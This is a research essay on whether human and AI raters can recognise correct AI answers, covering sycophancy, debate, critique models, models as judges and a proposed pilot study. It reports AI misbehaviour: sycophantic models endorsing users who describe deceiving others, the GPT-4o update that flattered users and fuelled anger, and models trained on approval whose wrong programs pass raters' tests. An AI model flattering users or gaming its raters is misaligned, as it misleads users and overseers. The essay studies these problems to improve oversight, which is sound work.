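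*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50 per cent more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. It also describes two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their lives. Participants who talked to a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace, yet they rated its replies as better and trusted it more.

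In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose which they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen 54.6 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. They may have known what they were choosing, in which case their choice was not a mistake about quality. A developer who recorded only the choice could still mistake it for a judgement that the advice was good.

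OpenAI learned this with ChatGPT, which 500 million people used every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 25 April 2025 the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with several other changes. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

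Before the release, OpenAI's automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but they did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and no evaluation in the release process measured it. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' impressions and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

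This is OpenAI's own early assessment, and the company did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs-up signal. But unlike the reading task, which used an artificial set-up, this case involved real users, who approved of a model that OpenAI withdrew within days because of its behaviour.

The testers may have noticed more than the users because they spent a long time with each new version and knew OpenAI's written rules for the model's behaviour. A user who presses thumbs-up is usually judging a single reply, and a reply that agrees with her may well be correct. To find out whether the model would agree with her whatever she said, she would have to ask again while taking the opposite view.

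## Can better procedures or AI assistance help raters recognise good answers?

Asking a chatbot the same question from the opposite side takes a minute and needs no expertise. Developers could build steps like this into every rater's work, or give raters an AI system that looks for mistakes. Whether this helps should depend on why a rater might accept a wrong answer. A rater who lacks time to check needs different help from one who knows enough to catch the error but has stopped expecting errors.

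### Changing how raters work

More time and access to sources should help raters who would otherwise judge an answer by how it reads, like those in Wen and colleagues' experiment who had three minutes for a long story. But Recchia and colleagues gave freelancers about 20 minutes and access to the whole web, and the freelancers did no better than if they had accepted every one of GPT-4's answers. In the second half of that study they could take longer, but few did.

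Telling people what to look up did not help either. For each answer, about half of the freelancers also received a list of AI-written research questions, such as what a particular Lojban verb means. Freelancers with the list were right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent without it. Experts thought only about 40 per cent of the suggested questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. People with the list moved towards GPT-4's answer less than people without it when the answer was right, and just as much when it was wrong.

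Raters could also write down their own answers before seeing the model's, in case a fluent wrong answer would keep them from thinking of the right one. Everyone in Recchia's experiments answered first, so we can't tell from them how much this step helps, but it is not enough by itself. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people whether claims about COVID-19 were true and then had an AI adviser argue for one side. In 140 sessions, the adviser argued for the wrong answer to a person who had started with the right one. The person kept the right answer in only 49 per cent of those sessions.

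A rater's first answer can still help the developer, who can send the model's answer for closer checking whenever the two differ. This works best where raters can often produce the answer themselves. On harder tasks, their first answers are mostly guesses. In Recchia's experiment with GPT-3.5, people chose correctly between two options only 55 per cent of the time before they talked to the model.

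Judging an answer claim by claim should help raters who would otherwise confirm one claim and trust the rest, because it requires a verdict on every claim, including doubtful ones. Raters may still miss errors, as people often did when they checked short stories sentence by sentence.

Recchia and his co-authors tried the method with models instead of people. One model split answers into single facts, a program checked each fact by searching the web, and a model weighed the results. This was no more accurate than asking a model the original question directly.

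Checking every claim also gives raters more chances to reject a good answer. If a rater wrongly rejects 2 per cent of true claims, and accepts an answer only if she accepts all 20 of its claims, she will reject about a third of the answers that contain no errors. Checking the individual claims is not enough either, because a conclusion may not follow from them even if they are all true.

Developers could also plant known errors among the answers, so that raters do not become lenient because errors are rare. The closest evidence comes from people searching pictures for rare objects. In 2007, Jeremy Wolfe's team tried several ways to stop people from missing these objects, and most failed. A short burst of practice with common objects and feedback on each response did work. People then kept to a better criterion for deciding whether an object was present, even when the objects became rare again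 and the feedback stopped.

The signal detection formulas give an estimate of how much planted errors might help raters. Suppose 1,000 answers contain 10 errors, and a rater with a d' of 3 uses the criterion that gives her the fewest mistakes overall. She will miss about five of the errors. If the developer adds 100 planted errors and she adjusts her criterion to match, she will miss only about two of the original ten. She will also reject about 13 correct answers instead of one, and will have 100 more answers to judge. This is worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one.

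Planted errors also let the developer measure each rater's false-alarm rate, because those answers are known to be wrong. Both benefits depend on the planted errors resembling the model's own. If the planted errors are easier to spot, raters may learn to look only for the easy kind, and their measured false-alarm rate will be too low.

### Pointing to the flaw

A critique makes the rater's task easier because she only has to decide whether a described flaw is real, not find it herself. For example, if a program treats every fourth year as a leap year, a critic can just name 1900, which was not a leap year, and the rater can run the program on that year.

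In an early test of AI assistance, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise summaries (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). People who could read its critiques found about 50 per cent more flaws. The critiques also helped them find flaws in summaries that people had written to be misleading.

Nat McAleese and colleagues did the same for computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63 per cent of the time. The model also caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it reported some that did not exist. People working with the model caught about as many real bugs as the model did alone, and reported fewer imaginary ones.

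False objections cause the most trouble when real flaws are rare. Suppose a critic objects to 80 per cent of wrong answers and 10 per cent of correct ones. If one answer in a hundred is wrong, only about one objection in 13 will concern a wrong answer. The critique is useful only if raters can check the objections. Otherwise, a rater who follows every objection will reject a tenth of the correct answers, while one who gets used to baseless objections may start to ignore them all.

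Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found a similar condition using weaker models in place of human raters. One model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its solution. A critic then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In three of the five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge, adding the critic reduced the rate at which the judge accepted incorrect solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points, without making it reject many more correct ones. In the other two, the critic made no difference.

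Where the critic helped, it was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two pairings where it didn't help, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge checked solutions much less often once it had the critic's opinion to summarise. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, particularly since the most capable models were also the ones that benefited. But people may also check less when they are given an opinion. The dermatologists who gave up correct answers because a cited source seemed to support the AI system were relying on testimony too.

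In these experiments, one critique gave most of the benefit. Further rounds, in which the solver and critic replied to each other, made no measurable difference to the judge.

Critics may not keep up with the models they criticise. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models were better critics but also wrote answers that were harder to criticise, as Elasky and colleagues note.

### Two models before a judge

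In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a method called debate, in which two copies of a model argue for different answers and a judge picks the winner. Training rewards each copy for winning, so it should learn to expose the other's mistakes. The method relies on the assumption that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

The best-known early success was *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, by Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024). Two models argued over questions about a story that they could read and the judge could not. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for people who saw only the questions and the possible answers.

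The debaters in that experiment could help the judge simply by quoting parts of the story that the judge had never seen. Debate has a smaller advantage when judges can see all the evidence. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises several such results. In one study with model judges that had all the information, debate was not consistently better than letting them answer directly. Short debates also failed to help people with reading questions.

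Two newer studies tested debate on people who may have started with false beliefs. Rahman's team recruited 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19. In each session, a person judged a claim, then followed three rounds of argument by GPT-4o and could ask questions. Either two copies of the model argued for opposite sides or a single copy argued for a randomly chosen side.

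Carro's team used little-known scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They chose people so that about half started with a false belief about the topic. Each person either read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single adviser. The table shows how often people were right before and after the debate or questioning.

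| Topic and judges | Debate, before | Debate, after | Single adviser, before | Single adviser, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, all judges | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| COVID-19, mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| COVID-19, sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| Little-known science | 41.3% | 57.6% | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In the COVID-19 study, debate helped mainly by making people less likely to be talked out of correct answers. People with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6 per cent of debates, compared with 22.9 per cent of sessions with a single adviser. For sceptical people, the advantage of debate over a single adviser could be due to chance.

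The debate group in the study of little-known science started below 50 per cent, so its members would have gained almost nine of their 16 points by tossing a coin after the debate. With roughly 90 people in the group, their final score of 57.6 per cent is not clearly better than chance. The single-adviser group started slightly above 50 per cent, so guessing would not have raised its score. The study is better evidence that debate can shift false beliefs than that it reliably leads readers to the right answer.

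Combining several people's judgements helped more. When Carro and colleagues put people's verdicts to a vote, groups were right 62.5 per cent of the time after the debate, up from 43.1 per cent before it. Giving more weight to confident people raised the final figure to 65.3 per cent. Discussing the debate in a group did not raise accuracy, which was 63.0 per cent before the discussion and 62.2 per cent after it. Judgements made with at least 85 per cent confidence were right 75 per cent of the time, but they made up only 28 per cent of the total. A developer could keep these judgements and send the rest for closer checking.

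Debaters can also win by style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that persuasive tricks moved human verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used them.

The single adviser is also a weak comparison for debate. It argued for the wrong side about half the time, so a rater who always believed it would have been right only about half the time. A real chatbot is usually right, so raters who simply accept its answers are much harder to beat. Recchia and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no published experiment in which human judges using a method for supervising AI had done better than they would have by simply accepting the answers of a leading model that argued for the answer it preferred.

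### Seeing the model's opinion

Raters usually know which answer the model prefers, because that is the answer they are judging. In the experiment with GPT-3.5, Recchia's team tried to balance this by showing half of the participants an argument for each of the two possible answers before they talked to the model. Those participants moved less towards the model's preferred answer. Someone who started out undecided would on average have ended up 74 per cent confident in that answer if they had read the arguments first, and 83 per cent if they had not.

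People who had read both arguments were more accurate when the model was wrong. Over all questions, they were right 73 per cent of the time and the others were right 69 per cent of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. The model was wrong on only one question in four, which limited any overall gain. People who had read both arguments were also slightly worse at matching their confidence to their accuracy.

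Seeing the model's answer may also hold back the best raters while it helps the worst. In the later experiment, nearly all the freelancers who saw GPT-4's answers scored close to its own 75 per cent, with a standard deviation of 4 to 6 percentage points. The ten who did the research without its answers had almost the same average, but a standard deviation of 12 points. Two of them scored about 90 and 88 per cent, better than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and another two scored only 50 and 58 per cent. Ten people is a small sample, but if the pattern holds, a developer who knew who the best raters were might do well to hide the model's answers from them.

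AI systems can also help without giving an opinion. *Human-AI Complementarity*, a 2025 study of human raters checking facts, compared several kinds of help on sentences that the AI system had rated with limited confidence. Raters relied on the system too much when it showed its verdict along with its reasoning or its confidence. When they saw only the evidence, the search results or a debate, they were no less accurate than raters without help on the sentences the system had rated wrongly.

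However, hiding the system's verdict also makes raters less likely to agree with it when it is correct. They agreed with correct verdicts most often when they saw the verdict and reasoning together, and were then right on 84 to 86 per cent of the sentences that the system had rated correctly. The best kind of help therefore depends on how often the system is right and how much harm its errors do.

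### Can a model be the rater?

Developers already use models as judges, which are cheaper than people and aren't limited by time. This makes sense if models can recognise good answers that they would not have produced. Davidson and colleagues tested whether models can do this with facts. They trained eight small models on 150 invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease. Each fact appeared in ten wordings, but never as a question.

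Every model learned to recognise the facts before it could produce them. For a while, each model could accept the right cure and reject a wrong one, but could not name the cure when asked. When training continued on unrelated facts, the models soon lost most of their ability to name the cure, while their ability to recognise it declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher point.

Larger models show a similar pattern with real facts. When asked about share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash could neither produce nor recognise the facts that people had written least about. They could recognise but not produce facts with more coverage, and could do both when there was more coverage still.

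The models did worse when facts changed. Davidson and his co-authors replaced the answer in every training sentence with a new one. The models began to give the new answer and stopped giving the old one, but when asked to judge the two answers, they accepted both. The training data included no statement that the old answer was now wrong, and news reports often leave this out too. If a developer used such a model as a judge, it could reward outdated answers. The developer might not notice this by asking the model questions, because the model's own answers would be up to date.

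Models may also have a bias similar to the human preference for fluent statements. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) measured the probability that three small models assigned to the wording of different answers. The models generally assigned their own wrong answers at least as high a probability as correct answers from an answer key, so probability could not separate the two, and sensitivity was close to 0. Probability did separate the correct answers from randomly chosen wrong answers, with a sensitivity of 1.7 to 3.4. A model that judged answers by probability alone would therefore catch random errors but accept its own. Some of the difference may come from wording, since a model phrases its own answers in words to which it assigns a high probability.

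A second model can help detect a first model's mistakes, because it may assign them a low probability. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) tested this on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. Measuring how improbable the first model's answer was according to the second gave an average area under the ROC curve of 0.73 for detecting errors, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. On MMLU, the second model didn't have to be more capable than the first, as long as it came from a different family. On trivia questions, the first model's own uncertainty sometimes detected errors just as well.

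Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, combined the judgements of dozens of models that often accept wrong answers. They had one model write many answers to each question, then used the combined judgements to choose one. The chosen answers were right 87.7 per cent of the time on average, considerably more often than the first answer or the most common one.

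Their method gives more weight to accurate judges, but needs only a few questions with known answers to work out which judges those are. It relies mainly on how often the judges agree. In a simplified version, suppose each judge is equally accurate on right and wrong answers, and the judges make their mistakes independently. If two judges have accuracies a and b, then

P(they agree) = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

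Three judges form three pairs, which give three such equations. If the pairs agree 74, 66 and 62 per cent of the time, and each judge is better than chance, the judges' accuracies must be 90, 80 and 70 per cent. But if the judges share a mistake, they will agree on it, and the calculation will count that agreement as evidence of accuracy.

Good judges also tend to be good writers. In *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025) ranked 15 models by how well they answered requests and by how well they judged other models' answers. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.84 on one set of requests and 0.97 on another. Kruger and Dunning's students showed a similar pattern with grammar. However, GPT-4o set the standard for both rankings, so a model with similar preferences would have done well on both. The correlations were also much lower before the researchers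 removed the more than half of comparisons in which GPT-4o's preference changed with the order of the answers. Each model could still be better at recognising good answers than at writing them, but the correlation suggests that developers should not expect a poor writer to be an excellent judge.

It is unclear whether models judge debates better than people do. In the COVID-19 study, GPT-4o judges were right 69.8 per cent of the time after a debate, about as often as people, and 78.5 per cent of the time when given human-like backgrounds and beliefs. In the study of little-known science, reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though the drop could be due to chance. When several copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, copies in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. In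 panels of different models, those in the minority gave up wrong answers more often.

Fiction is a harder test because it has no answer key for checking whether the judge was right. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write stories, using a copy of the original model as the judge. The judge compared pairs of stories on one criterion at a time, such as whether the plot was clear. Every 100 training steps, they added a new criterion, which counted for half of the reward until the next one was added.

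Three professional annotators then each compared 500 pairs of stories, with one story in each pair by the trained model and the other by the original. They preferred the trained model's story 70.5 per cent of the time. All three agreed on 70.8 per cent of the pairs. If they had chosen independently with the same overall preference, all three would have agreed on about 38 per cent.

Training on its own judgements had improved the model's writing in a way that experienced readers could see. But the model was a weak writer to begin with. Even after this training, its stories lost 60 per cent of the time to those of an untrained model twice its size, in comparisons judged by GPT-5.2. The experiment does not show that a judge can keep improving a writer that has become much better than the judge.

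The changing criteria also mattered. When the researchers trained on a single criterion, the stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked after about 100 steps and then declined. When they gave a judge the whole list of criteria at once and had it score each story separately, the scores rose steadily even though the stories did not consistently improve, so the scores alone were a misleading measure of progress.

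## Which features of a task predict whether raters will judge it well?

Before developers collect ratings, they need some idea of whether people can judge the answers. They cannot always find out by testing the raters, because many tasks have no answer key. The experiments on memory, belief and AI outputs suggest six features to look for, and each leads to a prediction that could turn out to be wrong:

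1. Raters accept fewer wrong answers if they have time for a check that does not depend on how an answer reads.
2. They accept fewer wrong answers if these look different from correct ones.
3. They tell right from wrong better if they have the relevant knowledge and the task makes them use it.
4. They tell right from wrong better if the correct answers in the pool are more fluent than the wrong ones.
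5. They accept a smaller share of wrong answers if errors are common enough for them to expect some.
6. They accept a smaller share of wrong answers if nobody has trained a model for their approval.

Expecting errors should mainly make raters stricter, so they will also reject more correct answers. The other features should raise their sensitivity, d'.

### Time for a check

Vasconcelos et al. (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, varied how much work it took to check an AI system's suggestion. People had to say which of four exits led out of a maze after seeing a simulated AI system's suggestion, which was wrong a fifth of the time. They accepted more wrong suggestions in medium-sized mazes than in small ones. In the largest mazes, they accepted fewer when the system drew its route, since they could look for where the line crossed a wall.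 A written list of turns did not help. When the line changed colour after crossing a wall, people accepted none of the wrong suggestions, though only 15 people saw this version. Higher pay for correct answers also reduced mistakes, so people apparently weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it.

Even a quick check helps only if people do it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight factual questions, each with two possible answers. A fictional chatbot answered half of them wrongly. The last column shows d', calculated from the two rates.

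| What came with the chatbot's answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.3 |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.2 |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.2 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.1 |

The researchers had picked questions that most people got wrong in an earlier test, so these false-alarm rates are probably too high for ordinary questions. The differences between the rows are more informative. Explanations made people accept more answers, both correct and wrong, while links alone led them to accept more correct answers and fewer wrong ones. But 189 of the 308 people never clicked on a link. When the chatbot was wrong, people who clicked got the question right 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who ignored their links. Some of that gap may exist because careful people click more.

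Extra time seems to matter less when there is nothing to check. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), people who labelled the mood of tweets sped up from about 20 seconds per tweet to under 9, and their speed was unrelated to how often they agreed. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), where people corrected labels suggested by AI, total time on the task did not correlate with accuracy, but people who spent longer on the labelling itself missed fewer errors.

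### Errors that look right

Minor errors are much harder to catch than major ones. In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), people correctly judged 72 per cent of genuine AI answers, 53 per cent of answers with major errors and 29 per cent of answers with minor errors.

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me if You Search*, asked 560 people to rate the accuracy of such answers from 1 to 5. Without search results, genuine answers averaged 3.98, answers with minor errors 3.66 and answers with major errors 3.01. When people searched the web themselves, the averages were 4.16, 3.42 and 2.63. Searching helped, but people still rated answers with minor errors above the middle of the scale, even though about nine in ten searches turned up a correct answer. People who said they enjoyed hard thinking were better at spotting major errors but not minor ones. Effort may not be enough to catch a small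 error when the rater does not know the subject.

An error is also easier to spot when an answer contradicts itself. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, one chatbot answer said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7 per cent of wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3 per cent of those with consistent ones. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, though, and they may have been easier for other reasons.

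### Fluency in the pool

Researchers have to vary fluency and correctness independently to separate their effects. *Processing of veracity cues* describes an experiment in which the psychologists Reber and Schwarz printed true and false statements in either black or yellow on white. People judged the black statements true more often than chance, whether or not they were true, and judged the yellow statements true at the rate expected by chance. Schmidt and Heck note that experiments of this kind have had mixed results.

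A similar experiment used AI judges. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) interrupted a model's reasoning with unrelated true statements but left its answers unchanged. Nearly all the judges then accepted the answers less often. This does not show that people would do the same.

Unkelbach (*Reversing the Truth Effect*, 2007) proposed that people use fluency to judge truth to the extent that it is a reliable guide in their surroundings. Like familiarity, fluency helps raters only if wrong answers have less of it than correct ones. Suppose a rater knows nothing about the subject and accepts 80 per cent of fluent answers and 40 per cent of clumsy ones. If 90 per cent of the correct answers are fluent but only 30 per cent of the wrong ones are, she will accept 76 per cent of the correct answers and 52 per cent of the wrong ones. If 90 per cent of the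 wrong answers are fluent too, she will accept 76 per cent of both. A chatbot that writes everything smoothly produces answers more like those in the second case.

### When nobody expects an error

In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) studied people looking for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. Overlooking a cancerous cell corresponds to accepting a wrong answer. When one image in ten showed a cancerous cell, students missed 51.1 per cent of the cancerous cells.

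The researchers also ran an experiment with 290 users of a medical labelling app. In the images that needed labels, one cell in five was cancerous. These were mixed with feedback images, after which users learned whether they had been right. When cancerous cells were equally rare in the feedback images, users missed roughly 35 to 40 per cent of the cancerous cells in the unlabelled images. When half the feedback images showed cancerous cells, users missed fewer but wrongly flagged more healthy cells. This result matches the prediction about expected errors and supports planting known errors among the answers that raters judge.

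A rater may also have good reason to skip a check when errors are rare. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked a financial brief in a test where checking every line took 27 minutes and an error that got through meant 10 hours of lost time. A full check was worthwhile only if the chance of an error exceeded 27/600, or 4.5 per cent. The test did not involve people, but a company paying human reviewers would face the same calculation. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that verification can even become more expensive when output is very accurate, because people miss rare errors more often. It cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as an AI system becomes more accurate.

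### Eight tasks compared

The table applies the six features to eight tasks. Rare errors and training on approval depend on where the answers come from, so the last two columns estimate how much each would harm raters' judgements. An asterisk marks an entry with direct evidence from the same task or a very similar one. The other entries are predictions.

| Task | Time for a check | Wrong answers look different | Raters have and use the knowledge | Fluency goes with correctness | Harm if errors are rare | Harm from training on approval |
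|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical counterexample | Yes* | No | Yes | Does not matter | Little | Little |
| Short program with tests | Partly* | Partly* | Yes | Partly | Some | Much* |
| Long program | No | No | Partly | No | Much | Much |
| Prose proof | Partly | Partly | Experts only | No | Much | Much |
| Factual answer with sources | Yes, but often skipped* | Often not* | Partly* | Weakly | Much | Much |
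| Summary of an unread document | No* | Partly | No | No | Much | Much |
| Short story | No | To experts* | Experts only* | Unclear | Unclear | Some |
| Research plan | No* | No* | Partly* | No | Some | Much |

A wrong counterexample looks just like a correct one, but a rater can catch it by doing the arithmetic. Checking a short program is less reliable. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a rater wrote before training, but after training some passed all of the rater's tests.

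For the summary of an unread document, the entry on time relies on the same experiment's reading task. The entry on training has no asterisk because the reward models in that task were not given the story. For research plans, the harm from training is also a prediction. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* adds that AI systems may produce so much research that reviewers would have even less time for checks.

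Researchers could test the table by comparing its rows. If the same programmers had ten minutes to check each program, they should accept a larger share of incorrect long programs than of incorrect short ones. If they did not, checking time would matter less than the maze experiment suggests.

The row for prose proofs has no asterisks because the best figures on human graders show how often they agree with each other, not how often they are right.

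### Why agreement does not show accuracy

Developers without an answer key often use agreement between raters as a measure of quality. If each rater independently has a 90 per cent chance of accepting a particular answer, two raters will agree 82 per cent of the time. They will agree that often whether the answer is correct or wrong, although 90 per cent of raters judge it correctly in the first case and only 10 per cent do in the second.

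Raters may share a mistake because they rely on the same clues. Asked whether Sydney or Canberra is the capital of Australia, many people will think of Sydney's size and fame, which both suggest the wrong answer. Koriat and Yehudai (2026), in *Inter-Item Differences in Metacognitive Judgments*, describe a model in which people draw several clues from a shared pool, choose the answer that most of those clues support, and feel more confident the more the clues agree. Confidence then depends on how popular an answer is, so confident people are more often correct on questions that most people get right and more often mistaken on questions that most people get wrong. *Subjective Confidence in the Response to Personality Questions* reports this reversal in about 20 tasks.

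Asking more raters does not solve the problem. If each rater is right with probability p, independently of the others, a majority of three is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

Taking the majority vote of three independent raters raises an accuracy of 60 per cent to about 65 per cent, but lowers an accuracy of 40 per cent to about 35 per cent. When cancerous cells were rare, majorities of seven students missed even more of them than individual students did.

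*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) divides a rater's error into three parts: the difficulty of the item, the rater's lasting tendencies, and the circumstances of the moment. Averaging over many raters reduces error from circumstances and from tendencies that differ between people, but it doesn't remove error from a difficulty that affects everyone or a tendency that all the raters share.

High agreement among experts is therefore ambiguous too. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), experts and non-experts labelled attempts at social influence. After practice, the experts agreed with one another more than the non-experts did (0.405 against 0.286 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). This may be because the experts were more accurate or because they had learned the same conventions.

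### A pilot study

A pilot study with known answers could test several of the predictions at once. It might work as follows for one task, such as short programs or factual questions:

1. Researchers choose 100 questions with reliable answer keys and collect a model's own correct and wrong answers to each.
2. They write a fluent and a clumsy version of every answer. Other people confirm that the two versions make the same claims and that the fluent one is easier to read.
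3. They recruit people with similar backgrounds and match them in pairs by their scores on a short test. One member of each pair, chosen at random, writes answers, and the other judges them.
4. Each judge sees answers to four different questions: one correct and fluent, one correct and clumsy, one wrong and fluent, and one wrong and clumsy. The judge accepts or rejects each answer and says how confident she is.
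5. The judges then choose between a correct and a wrong answer to some further questions. Their scores, corrected for guessing, minus the writers' scores give the recognition advantage.
6. The researchers calculate the hit rate and false-alarm rate separately for fluent and clumsy answers.
7. They collect more ratings in the same way and train one copy of the model on them and another on the answer key. The reward model must see everything that the raters could see.
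8. New judges repeat the test on answers from the original model and both trained copies, without knowing which model wrote them.

If fluency only makes judges more lenient, fluent answers will have more hits and more false alarms, but d' will stay the same. If it also makes errors harder to spot, d' will fall. Last, the researchers should compare false alarms on questions that all three models got wrong. If false alarms rise more after training on ratings than after training on the answer key, that would support the prediction about approval.

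To estimate a proportion p to within a margin m, with 95 per cent confidence, researchers need about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

independent judgements. For a false-alarm rate near 35 per cent and a margin of 5 points, this gives 350 judgements of wrong answers. With 350 judges, the study would have that many for fluent wrong answers and as many again for clumsy ones. It could then estimate the difference between the two rates to within about 7 points.

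The judgements would not be fully independent, because some questions are harder than others. If judgements of the same question have a correlation of 0.1, spreading 350 judgements over 100 questions increases the margin of error from 5 to 5.6 points, while using 12 questions, as Kim and colleagues did, increases it to almost 10. Their statistical model, which allows for differences between people and between questions, would suit this study too.

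The pilot could not test the effect of rare errors because half of its answers were wrong. If only one in ten were wrong, judges would have to rate 3,500 answers to provide 350 judgements of wrong ones.

A study with 350 judgements of each model's wrong answers could detect a large effect of training, such as the 18-point rise in the false-alarm rate for programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Researchers would need almost 1,500 such judgements for each model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 35 to 40 per cent.
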